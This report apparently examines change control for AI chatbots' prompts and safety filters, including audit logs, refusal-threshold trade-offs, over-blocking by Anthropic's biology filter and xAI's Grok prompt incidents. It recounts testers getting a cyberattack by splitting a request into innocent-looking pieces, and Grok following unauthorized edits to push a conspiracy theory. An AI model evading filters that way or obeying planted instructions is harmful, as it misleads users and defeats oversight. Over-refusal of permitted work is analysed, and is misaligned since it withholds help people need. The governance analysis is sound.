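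*On the Use of Commit Messages for Corrective Software Maintenance* (2026), a review of studies about fixing software, found that commit messages often fail to convey what a change was for. *Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts* (Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 74 software professionals, of whom 34 followed no guidelines for prompts and three used standards set by their organization. However, that survey covered prompts that people type into coding tools for their own work, where a missing record does less damage than it would for a system prompt with thousands of users.

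### What happens when the reason is lost

Staff who don't know why an instruction is there tend to leave it in. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions across 1,867 code repositories, in files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over the file's life, and only 0.9% of instructions came with a recorded reason. People deleted old instructions less often than new ones, as one would expect if they had forgotten what the instructions were for. If the instructions were going out of date, people should have deleted old ones more often. Two-thirds of the deletions happened when somebody rewrote most of the file at once, after which the file began to grow again.

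Testing whether an instruction can be removed is a poor substitute for knowing why it was added. Two instructions may prevent the same mistake, so removing either one seems harmless, but removing both brings the mistake back. To be certain, somebody would have to test every combination. The median file had 39 instructions, which makes 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, combinations. A colleague who knows which failure an instruction was meant to fix can test for that failure directly.

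Chakrabarti then had language models maintain prompts over 51 rounds, working out hidden requirements from the failures they were shown. Without comments, the final prompts had 211% more instructions than the reference version. When the models could attach a reason to each instruction, the prompts had only 1.4% more and met just as many requirements (44%). In shorter tests, models that wrote comments but never read them lost about half the benefit, and models that used free-form notes lost nearly all of it. The successful comments had a fixed structure that recorded the failure, its suspected cause and how the instruction had performed since.

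These maintainers were models that started each round with no memory of the last, so human staff would presumably lose less without notes. Still, the result supports using separate fields rather than one large remarks box. It also suggests that Lindqvist should add an entry on November 17 with the actual number of refusals and leave the original prediction of 600 unchanged.

### Does requiring a reason help?

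There is some evidence that people make better changes when they have to justify them. Goodwin (2000), in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment*, tested three ways to stop forecasters from making unnecessary changes to a computer's figures. In one, the computer's forecast stood unless the forecaster explicitly asked to change it. In another, the forecaster had to record a reason for any change. Both made forecasts more accurate. The third, which asked for the size of the adjustment instead of a new forecast, worked less well.

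The first method required no reason, so part of the benefit may come from making people stop before they change anything. In a later summary of the research in *Forecasting* (2020), Goodwin reports that two other remedies, giving people guidance on when to adjust and preventing small adjustments, failed in an experiment. Asking for a reason is therefore one of the few low-effort measures with experimental support, though the people studied were forecasters, not people editing prompts.

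A required field also gets people to write more. Ma and Lopes (2023), in *Improving the Quality of Commit Messages in Students' Projects*, altered a program that students used to save their code. The standard version asked for a summary and an optional description, while the altered version required answers to both "what" and "why". With the altered version, 76% of messages meaningfully explained what had changed and why, compared with 17.2% with the standard one. The median message grew from 4 words to 16.

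The true effect is probably smaller. Ma and Lopes asked half the groups to use the altered program but did not require it, and only 125 of the 801 commits were made with it. The students who used it may have been more conscientious to begin with. Even so, 23% of their messages, such as "added STUFF (justification: xx)", gave no meaningful reason.

### The boilerplate objection

Hospitals have far more experience with requiring reasons for overrides, and much of it is discouraging. When a doctor dismisses a warning about a prescription, the software often asks why. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) examined 4.2 million dismissed warnings from two Saudi hospitals. For 43.3% of them, the doctor had picked "physician approved override" from a menu, which only repeats that a doctor dismissed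 the warning. For another 37.7%, the entry was "no overridden reason selected". Doctors typed an explanation in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those explanations were nonsense, such as "Gjgfh".

In other studies, doctors chose more sensible phrases, though these may be no more informative. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of warnings about drug interactions in primary care, the most common reason was "will monitor as recommended", at 43.9%. It was also the most common, at 33%, in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, and it also appears in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies. The phrase gives no date or measurement, so a reader can't tell whether anybody did the monitoring. In the primary care study, reviewers judged 158 of 496 dismissals inappropriate.

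A decision can be sound even when the reason recorded for it is empty. Two pharmacists checked 307 of the dismissals in the Saudi hospitals and judged 79% of them appropriate. The hospitals' software was producing about 4,700 warnings a day, and four-fifths of them concerned duplicate drugs, so doctors had good cause to click through. But the recorded reasons wouldn't help anyone find the bad dismissals.

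The objection is right about forms that people must fill in constantly. But if an operator makes only 30 overrides a year, its staff have time to spend half an hour recording each one. To keep full records infrequent, the operator should not require them for trivial edits, such as fixing a typo in a greeting.

The record is also more useful if its author has to predict a result that could turn out to be wrong. "Refusals fall from 1,800 to about 600 in the week of November 9" can be checked on November 17, whereas "improve user experience" fits any change. The approver should send back a record without such a number. The reason field is better as free text than as a menu, since most people will choose the first plausible option.

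Language models have made the problem harder to spot. A model can fill in all thirteen fields from the edited text alone, and the result will read much better than "tweak filter", but the edited text usually doesn't contain the real reason for the change. An approver can test for this by asking the author about an alternative they rejected, and should do so more often when the prose is suspiciously smooth.

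### Storing records as an audit trail

A spreadsheet would hold the pharmacy's records, but anyone with access could change a prediction after seeing the results. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose an append-only log in which any later change leaves traces. The log covers a model's whole life, from training data to incidents, including overrides.

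The entries come from two sources. Software writes technical events automatically. When somebody changes the prompt, a filter or another live setting, it adds an entry of the type "ServingConfigChanged". Other types cover a change in which users receive a new version, a triggered filter, or the opening of an incident. People write the entries about decisions, which are of three types:

- An approval names the person who agreed to something, their reasons and any limits. Barrow's agreement to a threshold of 0.75 on one page would be an approval.
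- A risk waiver permits an exception to the usual rules, for a set time or purpose. Barrow might allow the change to go live a week before the pharmacists have finished a second check.
- An attestation is a signed-off statement of fact, for instance that the pharmacists did read all 500 questions.

Recording decisions separately from technical events lets a reader compare them. If Barrow approved 0.75 and the software recorded 0.85, the reader can see the mismatch in the log. Both entries would probably be 0.75 if the engineer had typed them up.

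Every entry has the same core fields: an identifier, the time, the system, the person or program responsible, the event type, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. A "details" field holds everything else, including most of the pharmacy's thirteen fields. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that particular industries add their own rules, such as requiring approval before any deployment. A program could then check the log for deployments without an approval.

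### How a hash chain exposes an edit

The last core fields hold two hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text of any length. The same text always gives the same hash, and in practice any edit changes it. The software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. For the first entry, it uses the word "GENESIS" in place of the previous hash.

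The real function, SHA-256, is too laborious to compute by hand, but a toy version shows the idea. It starts with a fingerprint of 100. For each new entry, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the threshold in hundredths, and keeps the last three digits. In this example, Barrow approves a threshold of 0.75, an engineer mistakenly enters 0.85, and a colleague notices and restores 0.60.

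| Entry | Threshold | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approval | 0.75 | 7 × 100 + 75 = 775 | 775 |
| 2. Setting changed | 0.85 | 7 × 775 + 85 = 5,510 | 510 |
| 3. Setting restored | 0.60 | 7 × 510 + 60 = 3,630 | 630 |

To hide the mistake, the engineer later edits entry 2 to read 0.75. Anyone who repeats the calculation now gets 7 × 775 + 75 = 5,500, which gives a fingerprint of 500, but the log has 510. The engineer could change the stored fingerprint to 500, but then entry 3 fails the check, because 7 × 500 + 60 = 3,560 gives 560 and the log has 630. To conceal the edit, the engineer must recalculate the fingerprint of every entry from entry 2 to the end of the log.

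A computer can do that in moments. SHA-256 uses no secret, so someone who can replace the whole file can build a new chain that passes every check. Deleting entry 3 also leaves a valid chain, which now ends in 510. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but it can detect a shortened or wholly rewritten log only if somebody else has kept a fingerprint.

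They do suggest ways to strengthen it, such as digital signatures or registering fingerprints with an outside timestamping service. The pharmacy could simply email the latest fingerprint to its outside auditor every evening. If the auditor received 630 on Tuesday and can't find it in the log on Friday, someone has tampered with the log.

Small teams may already have a hash chain, because Git, which most developers use to store their code, links commits by hashes in much the same way. Git will record changes to prompts if the team stores them there, but not changes to a threshold that someone sets on a cloud provider's website.

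### What a valid chain leaves open

If an engineer changes that threshold without logging it, every hash will still be valid. To find the missing entry, someone has to compare the log with the live settings. The chain will also be valid if an entry is false, for example if Lindqvist invents the 500 questions.

The log also can't show what caused an outcome, only the order of events, as Ojewale and colleagues stress. It does narrow the search for a cause by listing what else changed at the time.

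There is also no evidence yet that companies with such logs make better decisions. Ojewale and colleagues built a small Python library to show that the design works, and they call for field experiments to test whether it changes how people behave.

### Sensitive content and retention

The pharmacy's evidence includes questions in which customers describe their children's illnesses and perhaps their own thoughts of suicide. The record is also sensitive because it identifies the page with the looser filter, which would be useful to someone planning a poisoning.

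*Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (Mushkani, 2026) addresses a similar conflict in government offices, where the public has a claim to know how officials instruct a model. Mushkani suggests publishing information about each change, such as its history and origin, while keeping the prompt text encrypted or open only to authorized reviewers. A private pharmacy would probably publish less, but it can make the same division among its own staff, most of whom need to know that the filter changed on November 3 but not the exact threshold.

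Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping personal material out of the log where possible. An entry can hold a short summary and a hash of the customers' questions, with a pointer to a separate store that fewer people can open. The log can also record who opens that store. They warn against using logs to justify surveillance of workers. There is also a practical reason to avoid this, since staff who expect punishment for a failed prediction will stop making precise ones.

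Separate storage also lets the pharmacy erase a question when a customer asks. Erasing text inside an entry would break the chain, but if the entry holds only a hash, the pharmacy can delete the question from the other store and leave the chain intact. It should then add a note that something was deleted, which Mushkani calls a tombstone record. However, a hash of a short text can reveal the text, since anyone can hash likely guesses and compare the results. To prevent this, the software can add a long random string to the question before hashing it, and delete the string along with the question.

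The change records take up almost no space, and the pharmacy should keep them at least as long as the assistant is running, because knowing why an old instruction was added may allow somebody to remove it. Conversations take up far more space, at more than 10 million questions a year. The app can stamp each one with the number of the configuration that produced the answer instead of copying the settings every time. Subject to any legal minimum or maximum, the pharmacy could keep the 500 sampled questions until somebody has reviewed the override after January 29, then delete them and keep the counts.

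## Justifying a new refusal threshold

The pharmacy's record of November 3 lists a bigger change that the chain rejected, which was to raise the threshold from 0.60 to 0.75 on every page of the app. The pharmacists had read too few questions about sleeping pills to support it. Suppose they have since read several hundred more, and the chain reconsiders the change. To keep the numbers simple, assume the whole app is still at 0.60.

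### What the change would cost

The new threshold would let through every question, harmful or harmless, that scores between 0.60 and 0.75. Suppose that 2,000 of the 200,000 weekly questions are harmful, and that staff estimate the filter's performance as follows.

| | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.75 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful questions blocked | 90% | 85% | −5 points |
| Share of harmless questions blocked | 8% | 2% | −6 points |
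| Harmful questions missed per week | 200 | 300 | +100 |
| Harmless questions blocked per week | 15,840 | 3,960 | −11,880 |

Raising the threshold would let the chain avoid 11,880 wrongful blocks but would add 100 misses. The change is worth making only if managers consider one extra miss less bad than about 119 wrongful blocks.

Leaving the threshold at 0.60 means judging that preventing one miss is worth at least 119 wrongful blocks. People who would refuse to weigh a possible overdose against any number of annoyed customers still make this judgment if they leave the threshold there. Wrongful blocks can injure people too. If one in 2,000 of the refused customers went on to guess a dangerous dose, the 11,880 refusals would lead to about six such doses a week.

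For any two thresholds, the break-even ratio is

(drop in share of harmless blocked ÷ drop in share of harmful blocked) × (harmless questions ÷ harmful questions)

For the pharmacy, this is (0.06 ÷ 0.05) × (198,000 ÷ 2,000) = 1.2 × 99 = 118.8.

The same ratio applies to the questions that score between 0.60 and 0.75, of which 11,880 are harmless and 100 are harmful. Pharmacists can therefore estimate it by reading a random sample from that range, where about one question in 120 should be harmful, without knowing how many harmful questions the whole app receives. They do need to recognize the harmful questions, which is difficult if someone planning an overdose writes like a worried parent.

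### If the share of harmful questions is wrong

The chain's figure of 2,000 harmful questions a week is a guess, and if that figure is wrong, the break-even ratio changes a lot, even if the filter's error rates stay the same.

| Harmful questions per week | Wrongful blocks avoided | Extra misses | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11,988 | 10 | 1,199 |
| 1,000 | 11,940 | 50 | 239 |
| 2,000 | 11,880 | 100 | 119 |
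| 4,000 | 11,760 | 200 | 59 |
| 10,000 | 11,400 | 500 | 23 |

A manager who thinks letting one harmful question through is as bad as blocking 100 harmless ones should loosen the filter if there are 2,000 harmful questions a week, but not if there are 4,000.

The pharmacists' first sample, which had 50 harmful questions among 500 blocked ones, helps narrow this down. With 2,000 harmful questions a week, the old filter would block 1,800 of them along with 15,840 harmless ones, so a sample of 500 should contain about 51 harmful questions. With only 200 a week, it should contain five or six. But this check assumes that the filter catches 90% of harmful questions, and reading blocked questions can't confirm that. To confirm it, staff would have to read questions that got through, and only about one in 900 of those is harmful.

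For the rarest and worst kinds of misuse, the share can be far lower. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes eleven months in which the company's filters did not run on chats by about 50,000 contractors. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so Anthropic later had a model review everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

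Even if all 62 had been harmful, that would be about one for every two million exchanges. With the pharmacy's error rates, the break-even ratio would be about 2.6 million. Contractors are not typical users, and the model may have missed some cases, so the true share among the public could be much higher. But a ratio in the millions would settle the matter for almost any question about paracetamol, though not for questions about biological weapons, because one successful attack could kill a great many people.

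### If some misses are much worse than others

The break-even ratio of 119 is calculated as if all misses were equally bad. Suppose that 95 of the 100 extra misses come from people who want to get high on cough syrup, and that the chief pharmacist considers each as bad as 20 wrongful blocks. The other five come from people planning an overdose, and each is as bad as 5,000 wrongful blocks. Together, the extra misses are as bad as 95 × 20 + 5 × 5,000 = 26,900 wrongful blocks, which is more than the 11,880 avoided. The chain should therefore keep the old threshold, even though a typical miss, at 20, is well below the break-even ratio.

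With only one planned overdose among the 100, the total would be 6,980 and the chain should loosen the filter. A second would raise the total to 11,960, just enough that the chain should not loosen it. The chain therefore needs to know what the most serious questions in the range are like, which an average doesn't show. If people planning an overdose mostly ask blunt questions that score above 0.75, both thresholds will stop those questions.

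A missed question also does harm only to the extent that the answer tells the user something new. The main model may refuse by itself, or the leaflet in the box may already give the answer. The harm from a wrongful block varies too. If the pharmacy used fallback, sending flagged questions to a weaker model, a wrongful block might be only a tenth as bad as it is now. The 119 blocks avoided for each extra miss would then be only as bad as about 12 outright refusals, which would make the looser threshold harder to justify.

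### Retraining and redefining

Unlike changing the threshold, retraining the classifier can reduce both misses and wrongful blocks. Suppose a retrained filter catches 92% of harmful questions and blocks 3% of harmless ones. It would miss 160 a week and wrongly block 5,940. Both numbers are lower than the old filter's, so nobody has to decide how many wrongful blocks are as bad as one miss. Compared with the old classifier at a threshold of 0.75, it would have 140 fewer misses but 1,980 more wrongful blocks. It would still be the better choice if a miss is at least as bad as about 14 wrongful blocks.

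A retrained classifier scores questions differently, so the chain can't reuse the old threshold. A question that used to score 0.70 may now score 0.40. Staff have to measure the errors again and choose a new threshold.

An operator can also reduce its false positives by changing its definition of "harmful". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, explains that the new model is allowed to search a program's source code for security flaws, but still not compiled programs, because attackers more often work without the source code. If a filter still blocks source-code searches after such a change, blocks that used to be correct become false positives. Anyone comparing error rates from before and after the change needs to know which definition applied to each.

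### How Anthropic launched Fable 5's biology filter

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it sent almost all biology questions to Opus 4.8 because Fable might help someone make weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 concludes that the underlying model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, but calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

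One of the company's tests used a harmless task of similar difficulty. Six biologists, three generalists and three specialists, were each paired with an expert in using language models and given 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Two of the generalists' teams scored higher than all the specialists' teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six teams are too few to show how much the model helped, but the result gave the company some reason to worry that the model could substitute for scarce knowledge.

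Dangerous and useful biology are also hard to tell apart. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the germ they want to stop, so someone developing a weapon can describe the work as vaccine research. The company therefore drew the boundary wide enough to include a "safety margin" of questions that were almost certainly harmless. It estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

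How strict the filter seemed depended on what people asked. Anthropic reported at launch that its safeguards, including those for other subjects, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. An operator that looks only at an average like this could miss that the product is useless for one group of customers.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test by a user, gave 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and showed where Fable's biology filter went wrong. Opus answered all of them, and Fable's filter blocked 43.

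| Subject | Blocked by Fable 5's filter |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The overall rate of 36% means little because it depends on the mix of subjects the tester chose. The high-school biology result is more informative. The filter blocked a question about natural selection in giraffes, and it blocked school biology at least as readily as virology, so it seems to have reacted to the subject more than to the danger. Fifteen questions per subject are too few to establish exact rates, but it is hard to attribute 15 blocks out of 15 in high-school biology to chance.

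In that test, a blocked question returned an error message instead of an answer from Opus. The tester warned that one such error could halt a longer multi-agent job. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, also reports that harmless requests stopped some users' sessions mid-task, and that the filter had become a running joke. In *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026), Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said that users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

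Anthropic replaced its invisible limits on AI development work within two days of the launch, but the retrained biology filter did not arrive until August. It cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, and its new rules set out harmless uses in detail. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks in Fable 5, so professional biologists gained little. Anthropic has since opened a program for them that checks who is asking and gives approved researchers a model with looser biology filters. A pharmacy could do something similar for staff who log in as pharmacists.

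### One error in numbers, the other in words

The 85% figure describes how often the filter triggered. For harmful requests and risky research, Anthropic wrote only that it had checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger", which could mean 99% of the time or 85%.

When harmful requests are rare, a drop in fallbacks is almost no help in judging how many of them the new filter misses. Suppose the old filter stopped 10,000 biology questions, ten of them harmful, and the new one stops 1,500 harmless ones. Fallbacks drop by 84.9% if the new filter also stops all ten harmful questions, and by 85.0% if it misses them all.

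Anthropic may have measured the misses and decided not to publish them, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. But a few weeks later, it reported on both misses and blocked legitimate work for cybersecurity. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1's cyber filter got the maximum score on a test of how many harmful examples it flags. It also blocked significantly less defensive coding work than Fable 5's filter did, though more than Opus 5's.

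Those figures are a much better justification, but they also have limits. If a filter already flags everything in a test, the test can't show whether the next version is slightly better. A test also can't cover every way to disguise a harmful request. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards and never got a working attack from that model alone. In four sessions, however, its testers got one by asking Fable 5.1 for innocent-looking pieces and using a weaker model for the critical steps.

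A little evidence comes from real use. In a threat intelligence report covering December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) describes criminals using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models for cyberattacks, but found no such activity on Fable or Mythos, the restricted version of the same model. This is reassuring about the strict launch settings, but it is weak evidence about the looser biology filter, which had been running for less than a month when the period ended. Undetected misuse would also be missing from the report.

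The 85% reduction that Axios lists among the improvements that came with Fable 5.1 on September 1 is probably the August reduction, announced again. According to the new model's system card, its biology safeguards are the same as Fable 5's. Counting the figure as a second cut would imply that about 2% of the original fallbacks remained.

### Was the strict launch justified?

Anthropic's argument is strongest when the alternative is delaying Fable 5's release. A biology student whose question went to Opus 4.8 got the model they would have had anyway, while programmers and lawyers could use Fable 5 immediately. The company could also loosen the filter later, but it couldn't take back an answer that had helped someone make a weapon. Given a small chance of a very large disaster, it was reasonable to accept many mistaken blocks for two months.

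The users' complaints show that those blocks did more harm than the argument suggests. A session that stops halfway is worse than an answer from an older model, and customers who leave may not come back when the filter improves. Blocking questions about giraffes also did nothing directly to prevent weapons. Such blocks may have been unavoidable for a while, since an exemption for schoolwork would need testing against people who disguise dangerous requests as homework. But the company's reasons are much stronger for blocking virology than for blocking school biology. An operator that launches with a filter this broad should say when it will review the filter.

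The pharmacy has a weaker case for starting strict. Its filter refuses questions outright, so a parent with a feverish child at 2 a.m. gets no answer. Its worst misses, though terrible, would harm one person or a few, and much of the information is on the leaflet.

### What to write down

The engineer can estimate the error rates, but has no special authority to decide how many refused parents are as bad as one answered poisoner. At the pharmacy, that is a job for J. Barrow, the chief pharmacist, who should sign a short statement that goes into the change record:

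> Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.75 on every page should cut wrongly refused questions from 15,840 to 3,960 a week. It should also raise the number of harmful questions that get past the filter from 200 to 300. A question is harmful if a full answer would help the person asking to hurt themselves or someone else. These estimates assume 2,000 harmful questions a week, which nobody has measured directly.
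>
> I consider one extra miss about as bad as 50 wrongful refusals. Most of the information is on the leaflet, and some customers we refuse will guess a dose. I will reverse the change if more than one in 50 of the questions scoring between 0.60 and 0.75 turns out to be harmful. I will also reverse it if we find one about poisoning another person, because my figure of 50 does not allow for that.
>
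> J. Barrow, chief pharmacist

Colleagues can usefully disagree with this statement. One may have better data on how many questions are harmful, and another may think 50 is far too low. Without the number, they might argue for an hour before finding out which point they disagree on.

The limit of one in 50 follows from Barrow's judgment that a miss is as bad as 50 wrongful refusals. By that measure, the change stops being worthwhile once there are fewer than about 50 harmless questions for each harmful one. The expected share of harmful questions is one in 120, which leaves some room for error, but the pharmacists have to read enough questions to distinguish one in 120 from one in 50.

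The chain shouldn't reuse the rollback condition from the children's medicines page unchanged. There, two answers that would help someone plan an overdose triggered a rollback, and pharmacists read 300 answers a week from this range. Across the whole app, a sample of 300 should contain two or three harmful questions even if every estimate is right. If the model answered them all and most were about overdoses, the old condition would trigger a rollback in many weeks even though nothing unexpected had happened.

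## Approving, releasing and rolling back a change

Barrow has signed the statement on the app-wide threshold, but nobody has changed the setting yet. First the pharmacy chain has to decide who else must approve the change, how many customers get the new threshold at the start, and how staff would quickly restore the old one. It also needs a faster procedure in case the assistant starts giving parents the wrong dose.

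### Routine, normal and emergency changes

ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services, sorts changes into three classes. Standard changes are routine, and staff can make them without asking because someone has already approved that type of change and the steps for making it. Someone assesses the risk of each normal change and approves it beforehand. An emergency change can't wait for this, so staff get quick permission from one person and do most of the paperwork afterwards.

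An operator can assign an override to a class by asking how many people it reaches, whether staff can undo its effects, and how bad the worst plausible outcome is. Restoring a threshold takes a minute, but it doesn't undo what a customer has already done based on the system's answer.

| Override | Reach | Can staff undo the effects? | Worst plausible outcome | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the opening hours in the system prompt | Customers who ask about hours | Mostly | A wasted trip | Routine |
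| Return the threshold to its last approved value | Everyone | Mostly | Needless refusals come back | Routine |
| Add the new syrup strength to the prompt | Parents who ask about the syrup | No | A child gets twice the right dose | Normal |
| Raise the threshold to 0.75 on every page | Everyone | No | Someone gets help with an overdose | Normal |
| Block all questions about the syrup, because the assistant is giving double doses now | Parents who ask about the syrup | Mostly | Parents get no answer and guess | Emergency |

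Short edits need the same approval as long ones, since one line about brevity made Claude Code worse. In a draft on security controls for AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) warns that "minor configuration changes could significantly alter model behavior". The draft covers predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants. NIST also plans a version for language models, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, and the warning seems at least as apt for them.

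A type of edit should therefore count as routine only after full reviews of earlier edits of that type have found no unintended effects. The pharmacy might review its first ten corrections to opening hours in full, and pre-approve the eleventh only if none of the ten changed the answers to a fixed set of medication questions. A program can rerun those questions after each later correction.

People in a hurry will be tempted to call their change an emergency. *CM-3*, the change rules of Tarleton State University in Texas, requires system owners to decide in advance how to identify emergency changes. The pharmacy could treat a change as an emergency only if harm is happening now or will happen before the next working day, and the change makes the assistant more cautious. A change prompted by the father's screenshot of a refusal would not qualify. If a faulty filter started refusing everyone,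 staff could return to the last approved setting, which is already a routine change.

### What the US government's control catalog requires

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53, already contains most of the controls an operator needs. It catalogs safeguards for computer systems of all kinds, and one chapter covers changes to a system's configuration. FedRAMP, the program that vets cloud services sold to US agencies, reprints that chapter in *Configuration Management (CM)* and marks which controls apply to those services. FedRAMP's Class D requirements are the most demanding.

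| Control | What the organization must do | FedRAMP classes |
|---|---|---|
| CM-2(3) | Keep earlier configurations so that it can roll back | C, D |
| CM-3 | Review, approve or reject, and record changes | C, D |
| CM-3(1) | Use software that blocks a change until the approvals arrive | D |
| CM-3(2) | Test a change before completing it | C, D |
| CM-3(7) | Check periodically for unauthorized changes | None |
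| CM-4 | Analyze the likely impact beforehand | B, C, D |
| CM-4(2) | Verify afterwards that the affected safeguards still work | C, D |
| CM-5 | Restrict who can make changes | B, C, D |
| CM-5(4) | Require two people to authorize certain changes | None |
| CM-6(2) | Take set actions after an unauthorized change to settings | D |

NIST lets each organization decide how many old configurations to keep, how long to store the records and how often to look for unauthorized changes, so one company can comply by checking hourly and another by checking once a year.

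The catalog's impact analysis covers only security and privacy, and a chatbot that flatters its users threatens neither in the usual sense. A company could therefore follow the whole chapter and still release such a chatbot. NIST's 2026 draft would extend the analysis to "model behavior and overall risk". Operators of language models can do that now.

### Two people, with different jobs

Dual authorization (CM-5(4)) is stricter than asking a colleague to review a change, because the software blocks the change until two people approve it. The two should check different things. Lindqvist's colleague in the app team can judge whether the change does what the record describes, while Barrow is better placed to judge whether 100 extra misses a week are acceptable.

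Neither approval would stop the typing error in the earlier example, where Barrow agreed to 0.75 and an engineer entered 0.85. The best fix is to have a program copy the number from the approved record into the live setting, so that nobody has to retype it.

Reviewers can also approve changes they have barely read, especially when an edit is short and its author is senior. The approval process could include a step where each reviewer asks a test copy of the assistant three questions of their own and saves the answers with the approval. This takes about ten minutes and leaves some evidence that the review took place.

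### Barriers against unreviewed edits

A rule against editing the prompt without a second person's approval is weak if everyone's password still allows it. It is safer to give no employee direct access to the live settings. A release program holds the only credentials for changing them, and it applies a change only if the log contains an approval by someone other than the author. Other routes to the settings have to be blocked too, such as the cloud provider's website, where an engineer could otherwise change the threshold by hand.

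Staff still need access to the system when the release program itself breaks. A common solution is an emergency account that opens at once, alerts several managers and records everything its user does.

Barriers to unapproved changes can fail, so a second program should compare the live settings with the last approved ones every few minutes and raise an alarm if they differ. A setting meant for internal use left Anthropic's filters off for some contractors' chats for eleven months, and such a comparison might have exposed the problem on the first day. When staff find an unapproved change, they should log it like any other. NIST's explanatory notes, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, include "unscheduled or unauthorized changes" in change control.

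### Grok's prompt edits in 2025

xAI had trouble with unreviewed edits twice in four months. In February 2025, a user asked its chatbot Grok to print the instructions it followed when naming the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. The list included an order to ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes the explanation of Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder: an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI removed the line once users had pointed it out. Babuschkin added that Musk was not involved and that "the system is working as it should", since xAI's open prompts had let users find the problem.

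According to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change. This fits poorly with the first explanation. xAI needed a barrier if the employee could publish the edit without anyone's agreement. But if reviewers saw the edit and let it through, a barrier would have changed nothing, and xAI needed reviewers who read prompts more carefully.

The second edit took effect at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14 and changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The bot began bringing up "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about South Africa, in answers to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the behavior stopped within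 a few hours and someone deleted many of the replies. xAI gave no explanation until late the next day.

xAI's statement, which Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* quotes at length, blamed a change that told Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". Whoever made it had got around the company's review process. xAI did not name the person. It promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised further checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

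A release program that refuses unapproved edits would have prevented this, provided that nobody could bypass it as well. FedRAMP requires such blocking only in Class D and does not require dual authorization in any class. Even without blocking, a simple test would have caught the edit within minutes. If a program had put twenty ordinary questions to the live bot after every change, several answers would probably have mentioned South Africa. This test works however the edit got in, because it checks the bot's answers rather than the approval records.

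xAI's promises met their first trial less than two months later. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to the code behind the bot brought old, abandoned instructions back into use. One told Grok "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The bot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's account, in which the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot.

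The round-the-clock team handled this poorly. xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8 and ran ablations to find the lines responsible. Sixteen hours from 11 p.m. is 3 p.m., so the bot apparently kept posting for at least three hours after somebody noticed. xAI could have switched the bot off before looking for the cause.

The promise of stricter review is harder to judge. The July failure came through a code change, so a rule about prompt edits might not have applied, and a reviewer comparing prompt files might have seen no difference. Comparing the complete request that the model received before and after the update would have revealed the lines that had returned.

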